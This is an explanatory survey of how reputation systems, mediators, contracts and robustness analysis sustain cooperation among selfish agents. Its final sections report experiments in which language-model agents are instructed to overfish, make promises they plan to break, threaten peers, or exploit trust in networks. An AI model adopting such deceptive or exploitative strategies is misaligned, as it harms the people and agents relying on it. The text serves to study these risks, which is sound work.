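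Shared records solve this problem but allow colluders to vouch for one another. When defectors claimed to have received 100 favours from each colluder they met, simple shared records failed at every population size. To prevent this, Feldman and colleagues count a favour only if a chain of favours connects it to the agent judging it. Agent B believes agent C's praise of agent A only to the extent that C has helped B. Colluders who have never helped an outsider therefore can't influence outsiders by praising one another. With this method, cooperation survived even when a third of the population colluded.

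An agent can also earn a good reputation honestly and then exploit it. In one simulation with permanent records, cooperation collapsed after a well-regarded agent started defecting and others copied it. When agents gave more weight to recent conduct, they soon detected such defectors and cooperation stayed high.

### The price of cheap names

An agent with a bad reputation can whitewash it by dropping its name and returning under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once, for example to praise itself or to collect the benefits a system offers newcomers. Both are easy in systems where agents can create new names for free.

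A system can discourage whitewashing by distrusting newcomers, but this also punishes the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the loss from this dilemma in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. A share α of the agents leaves after every round, and newcomers replace them.

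If names are permanent, agents can cooperate with everyone except those that broke the rules in the previous round. The average payoff is then close to 1. If names are free, a defector returns as a newcomer. Agents could threaten to stop cooperating after any defection, but then a single mistake or malicious agent would end cooperation for everyone.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is for newcomers to pay dues. When an established agent meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established agent sometimes defects. If there are 1,000 agents and a tenth leave each round, the established agent must defect in about 58% of these meetings. Of each round's 100 newcomers, about 90 meet an established agent, and about 53 of those lose a point instead of gaining one. In each of those 53 meetings, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2, so the system loses about 53 of a possible 1,000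 points.

These dues are just enough to deter whitewashing. An established agent gains 1 point by defecting against another. If it comes back under a new name, it can expect about 1.11 points less in the next round than it would have earned under its old name. It has a 90% chance of reaching that round, so its expected loss is also 1 point.

In general, the average payoff with dues is 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss grows as agents' stays get shorter.

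| Average stay | Share of newcomers each round | Loss compared with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 1% | 0.5% |
| 20 rounds | 5% | 2.6% |
| 10 rounds | 10% | 5.3% |
| 5 rounds | 20% | 11.1% |

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than requiring dues from newcomers. Dues are efficient because much of what a newcomer loses goes to an established agent. If newcomers had to prove themselves through low-stakes dealings with one another, that value would be lost. But dues are hardly fair to honest newcomers, especially those that leave too soon to collect any. The arrangement also fails if agents stay for fewer than about 2.6 rounds on average, because then even exploiting every newcomer would not deter whitewashing.

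### Fees, certificates and adaptive trust

An entry fee for each new name makes the dues explicit. If the fees go back to the members, nothing is wasted, but some agents can afford fees more easily than others. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which wealthy players feel the loss of money only a hundredth as strongly as poor ones. If a tenth of agents leave each round, the fee would have to be about 111 to deter a wealthy defector. A poor player would expect to earn only 10 points during its stay, so it would never join. A lower fee would admit poor players but let wealthy ones defect and pay for new names.

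Certificates avoid both problems. An intermediary checks who each applicant is and issues only one certificate per person for each community. Members cooperate only with certified names, so nobody can misbehave and then start again under a new one. The intermediary can use a blind signature, a cryptographic technique for signing a name without seeing it, much as a clerk could sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members can then stay anonymous but still be accountable for what they do under that name. Friedman and Resnick show that this system restores nearly full cooperation. Among software agents, the limit of one certificate would have to apply to the people or companies behind the agents, since one builder can run thousands of them.

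Feldman and colleagues' third option needs neither fees nor an intermediary. Each agent helps a stranger with a probability equal to the number of services recent strangers have provided divided by the number they have consumed. If strangers have provided 4 services and consumed 6, the next one has a 67% chance of receiving help. After three more strangers each consume one service and provide none, the chance falls to 44%.

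They compared this adaptive policy with two fixed ones, against defectors that changed their names after every transaction.

| Policy towards strangers | With shared records | With private records |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |
| Never help | Works | Fails, because cooperation cannot start |
| Adapt to recent strangers | Works unless turnover is very high | Much better than never helping |

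The adaptive policy penalizes honest newcomers only when many other newcomers are dishonest. But because all newcomers share one reputation, a malicious agent could keep honest competitors out by sending in a stream of defectors.

### BitTorrent

BitTorrent, a system for distributing large files, applied a norm of reciprocity among strangers on the open internet. People downloading a file exchange pieces of it, so they can upload to others before their own downloads are complete. Every ten seconds, a user's program, called a client, chooses which peers to upload to, favouring those that have recently sent it data fastest. It divides its upload capacity equally among the peers it chooses (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*).

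A newcomer has nothing to offer at first, so each client also uploads to a few random peers that have not earned it. In the standard version, a client has two of these trial slots and reassigns them every 30 seconds. These slots give newcomers their first pieces and help clients find better partners, while limiting how much each client can lose to strangers.

Two modified clients exploited these rules. One was BitThief, which Locher and colleagues built in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*. It never uploads any real data, yet it could download entire files at high speed, even when no peer in the network had a complete copy. Trial slots are one obvious source for a free-rider. Each client offers only a few, but a free-rider can collect more by connecting to more clients. If every client divides two slots among 50 peers, a free-rider connected to 50 clients can expect two slots at a time,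 and one connected to 500 can expect 20.

BitTyrant, the client that Piatek and colleagues built, does upload, but only as much as it needs to. They measured over 300,000 internet addresses in 2006 and estimated that a peer sending about 14 KB per second was almost certain to receive data in return. A peer sending 100 KB per second to each partner could therefore send much less and still get nearly the same response. BitTyrant estimates the minimum each partner requires and uses the capacity it saves to upload to more partners. In tests on more than 100 real networks, a user with 1 megabit per second of upload capacity got a median improvement of 70%.

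In effect, clients compete for a place among a peer's fastest uploaders, and each winner gets an equal share, so a client has no reason to upload faster than it must to win a place. *BitTorrent is an Auction* concludes from the two clients that users had no incentive to follow the protocol. BitTorrent nevertheless remained in wide use. Fast users gave away more than they received. Peers that sent Piatek and colleagues' test client about 250 KB per second were downloading at only about 150 KB per second. Slow users received more than they contributed because of trial slots, and most users were slow enough to have little reason to leave or demand a stricter norm.

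Default settings probably mattered as well. Exploiting the protocol required a special client, but 88% of the users in the survey ran one of four ordinary clients. Most people seem to have stayed generous because that was their software's default. This was not a stable equilibrium, since a user could gain by switching to BitTyrant whatever others did. Piatek and colleagues found that average performance could fall if everyone switched. Defaults may protect an open system of AI agents less, because builders who configure their own agents have more opportunity to notice and remove unnecessary generosity.

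### Registries for AI agents

AI agents from different companies already have a public reputation system. ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, provides one registry for agents' identities and another for reviews of their work. Anyone may register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator may review it. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, had not opened on the main networks by May.

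*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the first few months of records on three blockchains, which together listed more than 170,000 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
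| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The figures for Sybils depend on an indirect test. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from the same source, which could also link some unrelated people. But in the largest groups, reviewers moved from agent to agent, posting similar scores with the same labels, as automated accounts would. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task, so readers could not tell whether the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent.

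An agent's score is easy to change because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating and its built-in summary takes an average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, yet one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but fake top ratings could still inflate a score. An agent with one rating of 80 needs just one fake rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and an agent with ten ratings of 80 needs ten. On each blockchain, a single top rating was enough to bring the median agent to 90. On Base, that rating cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

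The standard's specification warns against averaging all reviews and leaves outside services to decide which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist. Forbidding owners to review their own agents also achieves little when an owner can open another account. As of May 2026, then, the registry identified agents but did not show which of them were fair.

A later proposal, *AgentValve* (2026), tries to limit what fake identities can gain instead of detecting them. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a payment between strangers depends on the trust that connects them. Suppose honest agents have extended one party $50 of trust in total. That party can create a thousand identities that vouch for one another without limit, but together they still have access to only $50. Feldman and colleagues' chains of favours work on the same principle.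 An honest newcomer has no access until someone trusts it, so it still has to find an agent willing to take the first risk.

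## Rules and institutions that allow for non-compliance

Reputations help agents avoid partners that break a norm, but in an open system some agents will break it anyway. A designer can allow for this by working out how many agents can ignore a rule before it fails, or by adding an institution that makes compliance the better choice even for selfish agents.

### How many agents can ignore a rule

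In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) treat a rule as a list of forbidden moves. They check whether a system still achieves its objective when some agents make those moves anyway. The calculation is the same whether an agent breaks the rule by accident, for gain or because of a virus.

In the paper's example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent A needs the printer and a PC at the same time, B needs the printer and a scanner, C needs a scanner and a PC, and D needs only a scanner. They take turns, and an agent that holds everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to get what it needs again and again.

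The rule works if A, B and at least one of C and D follow it. A and B must both comply because either could keep the only printer permanently. If neither C nor D complied, each could keep a scanner and leave B without one.

Ågotnes and colleagues define a rule's resilience as the largest number of agents that can ignore it, whichever agents they are, without defeating the objective. Here the resilience is zero, because A alone can defeat the rule. If A leaves, the resilience rises to one. If instead all four agents stay but need only a PC, it is two. By the same reasoning, buying a second printer would raise the resilience of the original system from zero to one. Adding capacity where a single agent can block the others may be easier than making that agent obey.

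If the objective has to hold whatever the agents do, a designer can easily check whether a particular group's compliance is enough by assuming that nobody else complies. Calculating the resilience is much harder because it involves every possible group of defectors. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 defectors from 100 agents, and no known method is fast in every case.

This approach treats all breaches alike. *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems* adds degrees of severity and duties to repair the damage after a breach. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose also distinguishing between offenders. Their system punishes some disobedience but also records it as a sign that the rule may need reform. It punishes trolls too, but gives them no part in reform. The fishing captain who openly lands 14 tonnes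 for a large crew could then be penalised and still help to change the quota.

### Colluders and agents with unknown aims

The printer example leaves out payoffs, so it does not show whether anyone would want to break the rule. Nash equilibrium does include payoffs, but it tests only whether a single agent would gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a group of bargaining agents whose equilibrium does not tolerate non-compliance. If all of them stay at the table, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No agent or coalition gains by leaving, so staying is an equilibrium. But if even one agent leaves, perhaps because its software crashed, all the agents who stay get 0.

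*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) therefore defines two properties. A combination of strategies is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* agents can make any of its members better off by deviating. (This differs from the resilience of a rule.) It is *t*-immune if up to *t* agents can do anything without making any of the others worse off. Staying at the bargaining table is *k*-resilient for every *k*, but it is not even 1-immune. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) calls strategies (*k*, *t*)-robust if they are *t*-immune and no coalition of up to *k* agents can profit by deviating, even when *t* other agents behave arbitrarily.

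Immunity is a demanding requirement in a social dilemma. In the public goods game with the doubled pot, one free-rider reduces each contributor's total from 20 coins to 15. Fining the free-rider does not restore immunity unless the contributors receive the money.

Many games have no robust equilibrium, but some gain one if the agents can use a mediator, a trusted party that collects and sends messages. The agents can sometimes replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. Halpern lists how many agents this takes, and the table applies three of his conditions to a group that must withstand two colluders and one agent that may behave arbitrarily.

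| What the method assumes | Condition on the number of agents *n* | Agents needed for *k* = 2, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other agents' payoffs | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 10 |
| Known payoffs, and a way for the rest to punish deviators | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 8 |
| Secure cryptography and a trusted directory of agents' keys | *n* > *k* + *t* | 4 |

An agent may still gain a little by cheating under the cryptographic method. All three conditions depend on the number of agents, so a Sybil attack could break any of them.

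Robustness can also require more time, as a protocol from Abraham and colleagues illustrates. Suppose two companies each hold a piece of a secret and must combine the pieces to read it. Each wants to learn the secret, but would prefer to be the only one that does. If they just agree to swap pieces, either can gain by withholding its own.

In the protocol, a mediator gives the two companies fresh pieces every round. With probability α the pieces encode the real secret, and otherwise they encode a dummy. The companies can tell which only after swapping pieces, and the exchange ends for good if either withholds its piece. Suppose a company gains 4 if it alone learns the secret, 1 if both learn it, and 0 if neither does. Withholding then yields 4α on average, while swapping until both learn the secret yields 1, so a company gains nothing by withholding if α is at most 1/4. With α at 1/4, the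 exchange takes four rounds on average instead of one. If learning the secret alone were worth 10, α could be at most 1/10 and the exchange would take at least ten rounds on average. Cryptography can replace the mediator, but the designer must still know these payoffs to choose α.

### A service built for selfish and malicious members

In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) built a working service on similar principles, in which members store backups of one another's files. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational, the three kinds of member. Byzantine members may do anything, because they are malicious or broken. Altruistic members correspond to compliant agents, and rational members to self-interested ones.

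The service works with *n* members as long as at most (*n* − 2)/3 of them are Byzantine, even if all the others are selfish. In a dormitory of 500 students, it could tolerate 166 Byzantine members.

Members sign their messages. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages prove that it misbehaved. Silence is harder to prove, so members refuse service to anyone who fails to send an expected message. They can also impose extra work on a member that replies late. Where the protocol lets a member choose between messages, each takes the same resources to send, so a selfish member has no reason to pick the wrong one.

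The guarantee depends on assumptions that do not hold in an open system. A trusted authority decides who may join and gives each member one identity. Selfish members must not collude (colluders count as Byzantine), must get a net benefit from the service, and must expect the worst from the Byzantine members. Aiyer and colleagues had co-workers, students and charities in mind, and explicitly exclude services that anyone may join.

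The service is also slower than one that isn't designed to handle selfish members. Agreeing on a batch of requests took just under 60 milliseconds with 5 members and 175 with 23. A comparable protocol without that protection took 15 milliseconds on weaker hardware. Aiyer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the digital signatures. Backups take up more space as well. Splitting a 20 MB file so that any seven of ten pieces can restore it produced about 31 MB of data.

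Moscibroda and colleagues introduced the price of malice in 2006 to measure the harm that malicious participants cause. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium with a given number of malicious participants, divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium when everyone is selfish. If selfish companies would lose $100 in total and one malicious entrant raises this to $150, the price of malice is 1.5. The ratio can fall below 1 if fear of attack leads selfish agents to take precautions that also protect others, such as removing viruses. Calculating it requires the number of malicious participants, which the designer of an open system can only guess.

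### A mediator that plays for its clients

Another kind of mediator acts on an agent's behalf. In a prisoner's dilemma with such a mediator, each agent can cooperate, defect or delegate its move to the mediator. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, but if only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
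| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 3 instead of 1 when the other agent delegates too. A selfish agent therefore has reason to delegate even if it will never meet its partner again.

The mediator needs no power over agents that do not delegate to it. It only has to follow its published plan and prevent its clients from changing their moves after delegating. If an entrant defects without delegating, both agents get 1, so the client still gets its security value. But if an entrant cooperates without delegating, it gets 0 and the client gets 5. An honest newcomer that has never heard of the mediator would suffer most, so the system should tell every entrant about it.

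### A contract that compensates the victim

Agents can also sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays its partner 3.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 2 would have this effect, but a payment of 3 also compensates the victim in full. An agent that signs and cooperates gets 3 even if its partner defects out of malice, so mutual cooperation becomes 1-immune.

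The contract requires more enforcement than the mediator does, because someone must observe both moves and collect the payment. A stranger could defect and disappear, so each agent would probably have to deposit 3 in advance. If an entrant refuses to sign, the agents play the ordinary game, and two selfish agents get 1 each.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) studies a related remedy, in which agents pass part of their rewards to one another. This does not require shared expectations about conduct, so agents that have just met can use it. In this prisoner's dilemma, each agent would have to pass 40% of its payoff to the other. An agent that defects on a cooperator would then keep 3 of its 5 points, no more than it would get by cooperating.

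Refusals do more damage in larger groups. Suppose ten agents hold 1 unit each, and whatever they contribute is tripled and split equally among all ten. Each gets 3 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. If a mediator contributes for the agents only when all ten delegate to it, a single refusal can leave everyone with 1.

The mediator could instead contribute when at least nine delegate. One agent can then stay out without ending the others' cooperation, but it gets 3.7 while the nine contributors get 2.7 each. None of the nine would gain by leaving, since its payoff would fall to 1. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, even an envious contributor would need an α above 15 to prefer leaving. The arrangement is therefore stable but unequal, and it gives every builder a reason to enter an agent that refuses to delegate, in the hope that the others will give in.

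### How language models use these institutions

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several institutions using language models as players. They used six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models, totalling more than 50,000 decisions.

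The models played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- In the public goods game, three players get 1.5 each if all contribute and 1 each if nobody does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus $2, and the other gets the cheaper price minus $2. Each seller has a reason to undercut the other until both name $2.
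- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, they get 0 and 20. If neither cooperates, they get 4 each.

Tewolde and colleagues tested four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and players saw their partner's record, either alone or with the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted on the proposals and then decided whether to use the winner.

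The table gives the average payoffs. The combined score is 0% if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Combined | Combined after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 32% | Not measured |
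| Reputation, longer records | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts and mediation had the highest combined scores, although repetition did better than either in the trust game.

Contracts did better than mediation mainly because weaker models used them more reliably. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". Proposals varied in quality, but one good proposal was often enough, since the players could vote for it.

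Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions defected 50% to 100% of the time in its first round under the reputation condition. Models even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and showing them longer records reduced cooperation further. But the models had no shared rule for judging these records, such as Stern Judging, so the experiment does not show how well reputation works when agents share such a rule.

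Tewolde and colleagues also tried a stag hunt, where the obstacle to cooperation is fear that the other player won't cooperate, and the mechanisms ranked quite differently. With full cooperation worth 5, players averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 when they could see their partner's record. The contracts may have been too complicated for weaker models.

To simulate competition, Tewolde and colleagues then let models with higher payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this removed the more cooperative models, and the combined score fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose to at least 99%. Models that failed to use the mechanism earned less and became rare, which raised the payoffs of the rest.

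Selection worked on a fixed set of six models, none of them designed to exploit the others. In an open system, developers can keep adding weak or hostile agents, so cooperation may never settle at such a high level.

### Whether selfish agents are enough

Tewolde and colleagues describe their approach as "morality-agnostic", and their results give some support to the idea that good institutions make fair-minded agents unnecessary. The models cooperated, but their justifications mostly cited their own payoffs and what other self-interested players would do, and almost never mentioned a wish to reduce inequality.

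Selfish agents can also agree on very unequal terms. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a mediator might, when both agents delegate, always cooperate for agent A but cooperate for agent B only 40% of the time. A would then average 1.2 and B would average 4.2. Both get more than the 1 they would get without the mediator, so two selfish agents would delegate. Whoever writes the mediator's plan is in effect making an offer in an ultimatum game. If A's builder has given A a credible policy of refusing unequal offers, B's builder has a reason to propose equal terms.

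The rules of the experiment excluded this kind of mediator by requiring each mediator to make the same move for everyone who delegated. Each contract also had to attach the same payment to an action, regardless of who took it. The researchers thus built some equality into the institutions.

Payoffs under contracts were still unequal. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 and Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude would have got at least 1 by refusing every contract and contributing nothing. These averages are imprecise, and Claude's rose to 1.15 after selection, but the contracts clearly did not guarantee each signatory its security value, the payoff it could secure whatever the others did. Tewolde and colleagues also cite theoretical work on contracts that rule out wasteful outcomes but divide the gains unequally.

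Whoever runs the institution must also be trustworthy. In the experiment, the researchers' software carried out every plan and payment correctly. In an open system, an intermediary that holds a deposit of 3 from each of two agents could keep all 6. A selfish intermediary will return the money only if its future business is worth more than the 6 or someone can punish it. Publishing a mediator's code helps only if that is the code that runs. The agents could replace the mediator with messages among themselves if few enough of them are dishonest or colluding.

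Agents that will soon leave are a smaller problem for mediators and contracts than for repetition, because a mediator or a contract backed by a deposit gives them a reason to cooperate even in a single encounter. An agent's incentives change if it has interests outside the game. Suppose a competitor pays a signatory 2 points to defect. After paying compensation, the signatory gets 4 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. A larger deposit would deter it, but the designer may not know about the bribe. The partner still gets 3 because the contract provides full compensation.

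A malicious agent can avoid even that by refusing to sign, which leaves its partner with 1. No contract between the two can prevent this, so the partner needs the option of dealing with someone else.

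## Language-model groups with an uncooperative member

An agent that can choose its partners can leave one that refuses every fair arrangement, but agents that share a resource such as a lake cannot, and a member that takes too much leaves less for everyone. Since 2024, researchers have put uncooperative members into groups of language-model agents to see how the others respond. In most of these studies, the researchers instructed an agent to be uncooperative, so the results show how exploitation affects a group but not how often it would arise without such instructions.

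### A greedy newcomer

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource for up to 12 months. Its fishery uses the same numbers as the lake with five boats, but with months instead of seasons, so five agents can each land 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. Every month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The lake collapses if fewer than 5 tonnes remain. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

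In the newcomer test, four agents running GPT-4o fished by themselves for the first three months. Their instructions described them as locals who cared about their village. A fifth agent joined in month four without having seen any of their earlier dealings. Piatti and colleagues instructed it to make money, to break rules if necessary, and not to care whether any fish remained.

The table compares these runs with ordinary GPT-4o groups. Equality is 100 when every agent takes the same total. The newcomer figures for pollution follow from the overall averages.

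| Scenario | Runs lasting 12 months, ordinary group | Runs lasting 12 months, with newcomer | Equality, ordinary group | Equality, with newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 98.0 | 85.8 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 94.7 | 86.7 |
| Pollution | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 90.5 | about 43 |
| All | 53.3% | 33.3% | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The fall in the survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3% is a difference of only three runs out of 15. The newcomer was also one of several differences between the two conditions, since the ordinary groups had five members from the start and neutral instructions. The averages imply that the pollution runs with a newcomer lasted only about 3.4 months, so at least one seems to have collapsed before the newcomer arrived. The test therefore provides weaker evidence that a greedy member destroys the resource than that it makes outcomes less equal.

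The fishery may have survived because the group was cautious. Ordinary GPT-4o agents caught about 6 tonnes a month each, when 10 each was sustainable. If four agents catch 6 tonnes each, a fifth can catch 26 before the stock starts to shrink, so a newcomer could take over four times as much as anyone else without ending the run.

Discussion may also have helped. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in month four and smaller ones afterwards. Piatti and colleagues attribute this change to the monthly discussions, in which the four locals persuaded it to accept their limit. The group could not fine anyone, so it relied mainly on persuasion. The researchers did not repeat the newcomer test without discussion, but in ordinary groups, removing discussion increased overuse by 22%.

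### Defectors with a plan

GovSim's newcomer acted on one fixed instruction. A more capable exploiter might cooperate until the others trusted it. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, gave one agent in a GovSim group of four a plan for the whole run, using one of six strategies:

- Greedy exploitation means taking more than a fair share, often while sounding cooperative.
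- Strategic deception means making promises and planning to break them.
- Threats pressure others into giving up part of their share.
- Punishment means harming agents that break rules or compete, even at a cost to the punisher.
- First-mover advantage means taking a large share early so that the others have to adjust.
- Panic buying means taking too much for fear that others will do so first.

Before each run, a language model writes several plans for the agent. Each plan specifies what to say, how much to take and how strongly to pursue the strategy in every round. The system discards plans that break the simulation's rules or do not fit the strategy. It scores the others on how well they carry out the strategy, how much they earn, how hard they are to detect and how persuasive they are. After every round, it revises the remaining rounds of the highest-scoring plan to fit the conversation.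 An agent can therefore behave well for several rounds and then defect once the others believe its promises.

The table compares fully cooperative groups with groups containing one uncooperative agent, averaged over the six strategies.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Full-length runs, all cooperative | Full-length runs, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
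| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

Only the two GPT models managed the resource perfectly when everyone cooperated. The Mistral 7B groups failed in the first round with or without a defector, so their results are not evidence of a defector's effect.

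Planning made uncooperative agents much more harmful. On a combined measure of the group's health, a cooperative GPT-4.1-mini group scored 100. One uncooperative agent with a single unchecked plan reduced the score to about 51, and using the best of several plans reduced it to 27. Tests that simply tell an agent to be greedy may therefore underestimate the harm a determined builder could cause.

Greedy and first-mover agents ended the fishery fastest, while deceptive agents let it last longer. Punishers did the least damage because they acted only when another agent overused the resource. Kulshreshtha and colleagues count punishers as uncooperative, but an agent that accepts a loss to punish overfishing is close to what Fehr and Schmidt call an enforcer.

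These defectors were probably not very good at exploitation. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average catch per agent fell from 120 to 47.7, and the inequality index (0 when all catches are equal) rose to 0.3. In a group of four, an index of 0.3 means that no agent took more than about 55% of the total, or roughly 105, which is less than the 120 the defector would have caught by cooperating. A patient exploiter would preserve the fish stock and take whatever the others left, producing inequality without a collapse.

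### Persistent defectors in a network

A group that shares a lake cannot withhold fish from just one member. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could respond to each partner separately. Each of 104 agents in a network played the prisoner's dilemma with about six neighbours for five rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Five agents had instructions to exploit trust and never forgive. Ordinary agents knew which neighbour they were playing and what it had done in the last three rounds.

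With the defectors present, the share of cooperative moves fell from 95.4% to 83.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. These shares include the defectors' own moves, so they would have fallen somewhat even if the other agents had not reacted.

A rough calculation shows that ordinary agents must also have cooperated less with one another. All the agents together make 624 moves a round. The five defectors make about 30 of these, and their neighbours make about 30 in reply. If all 60 moves were defections and nothing else changed, the cooperation rate would be about 86% for GPT-5.5 and 70% for GLM-4.7. Both actual rates were lower.

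The agents' memory is a possible cause. After every round, each ordinary agent rewrote a private note of at most two sentences about all its games, focusing on whether cooperation or defection felt safer. After the last round, one agent that a defector had exploited wrote "cooperation feels unsafe". An agent that reaches such a general conclusion earlier may also defect against honest neighbours. Keeping a separate note on each partner might prevent this.

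Other agents were too patient. In one published game, an ordinary agent retaliated in the second round, then cooperated twice more, hoping to restore trust. It scored 2 points over the five rounds, and the defector scored 17.

Chen and colleagues also studied extremists who try to change opinions. In a simulated financial crisis, agents rated, among other things, how willing they were to withdraw their savings or spread rumours. Their ratings moved about 2.8 points towards panic on a seven-point scale, whether the group contained one extremist or ten. The baseline ratings were taken before any discussion, so agents might have become more alarmed by discussing the crisis even without an extremist.

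The outcome also depended on the model. In a simulated election, agents running three of the models ended up 2.8 to 2.9 points closer to the extremists' position. Those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.5 points in the first round but ended only 0.9 points from where they had started.

### When users copy what pays

An uncooperative agent does more lasting damage if other builders copy it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this copying with strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. In some prompts they asked for a strategy that put the group first, and in others for one that put the agent first.

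In the simulation, 512 users each choose a model and one of these two attitudes. Their programs play 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares its payoff with another user's, and is more likely to copy that user's choices the better that user did. The programs cannot exchange messages, and they can see how many members cooperated in the last round but not which ones.

The groups played a public goods game, a game in which everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes, and a game with a shared resource that regrows. In the table, welfare is 0% for the worst possible total and 100% for the best.

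| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the larger groups in all three games, partly because a cooperator gets less back in a larger group. In the public goods game, contributions double before everyone shares them equally, so a player who contributes one unit gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment therefore changed the incentive to defect along with the group's size.

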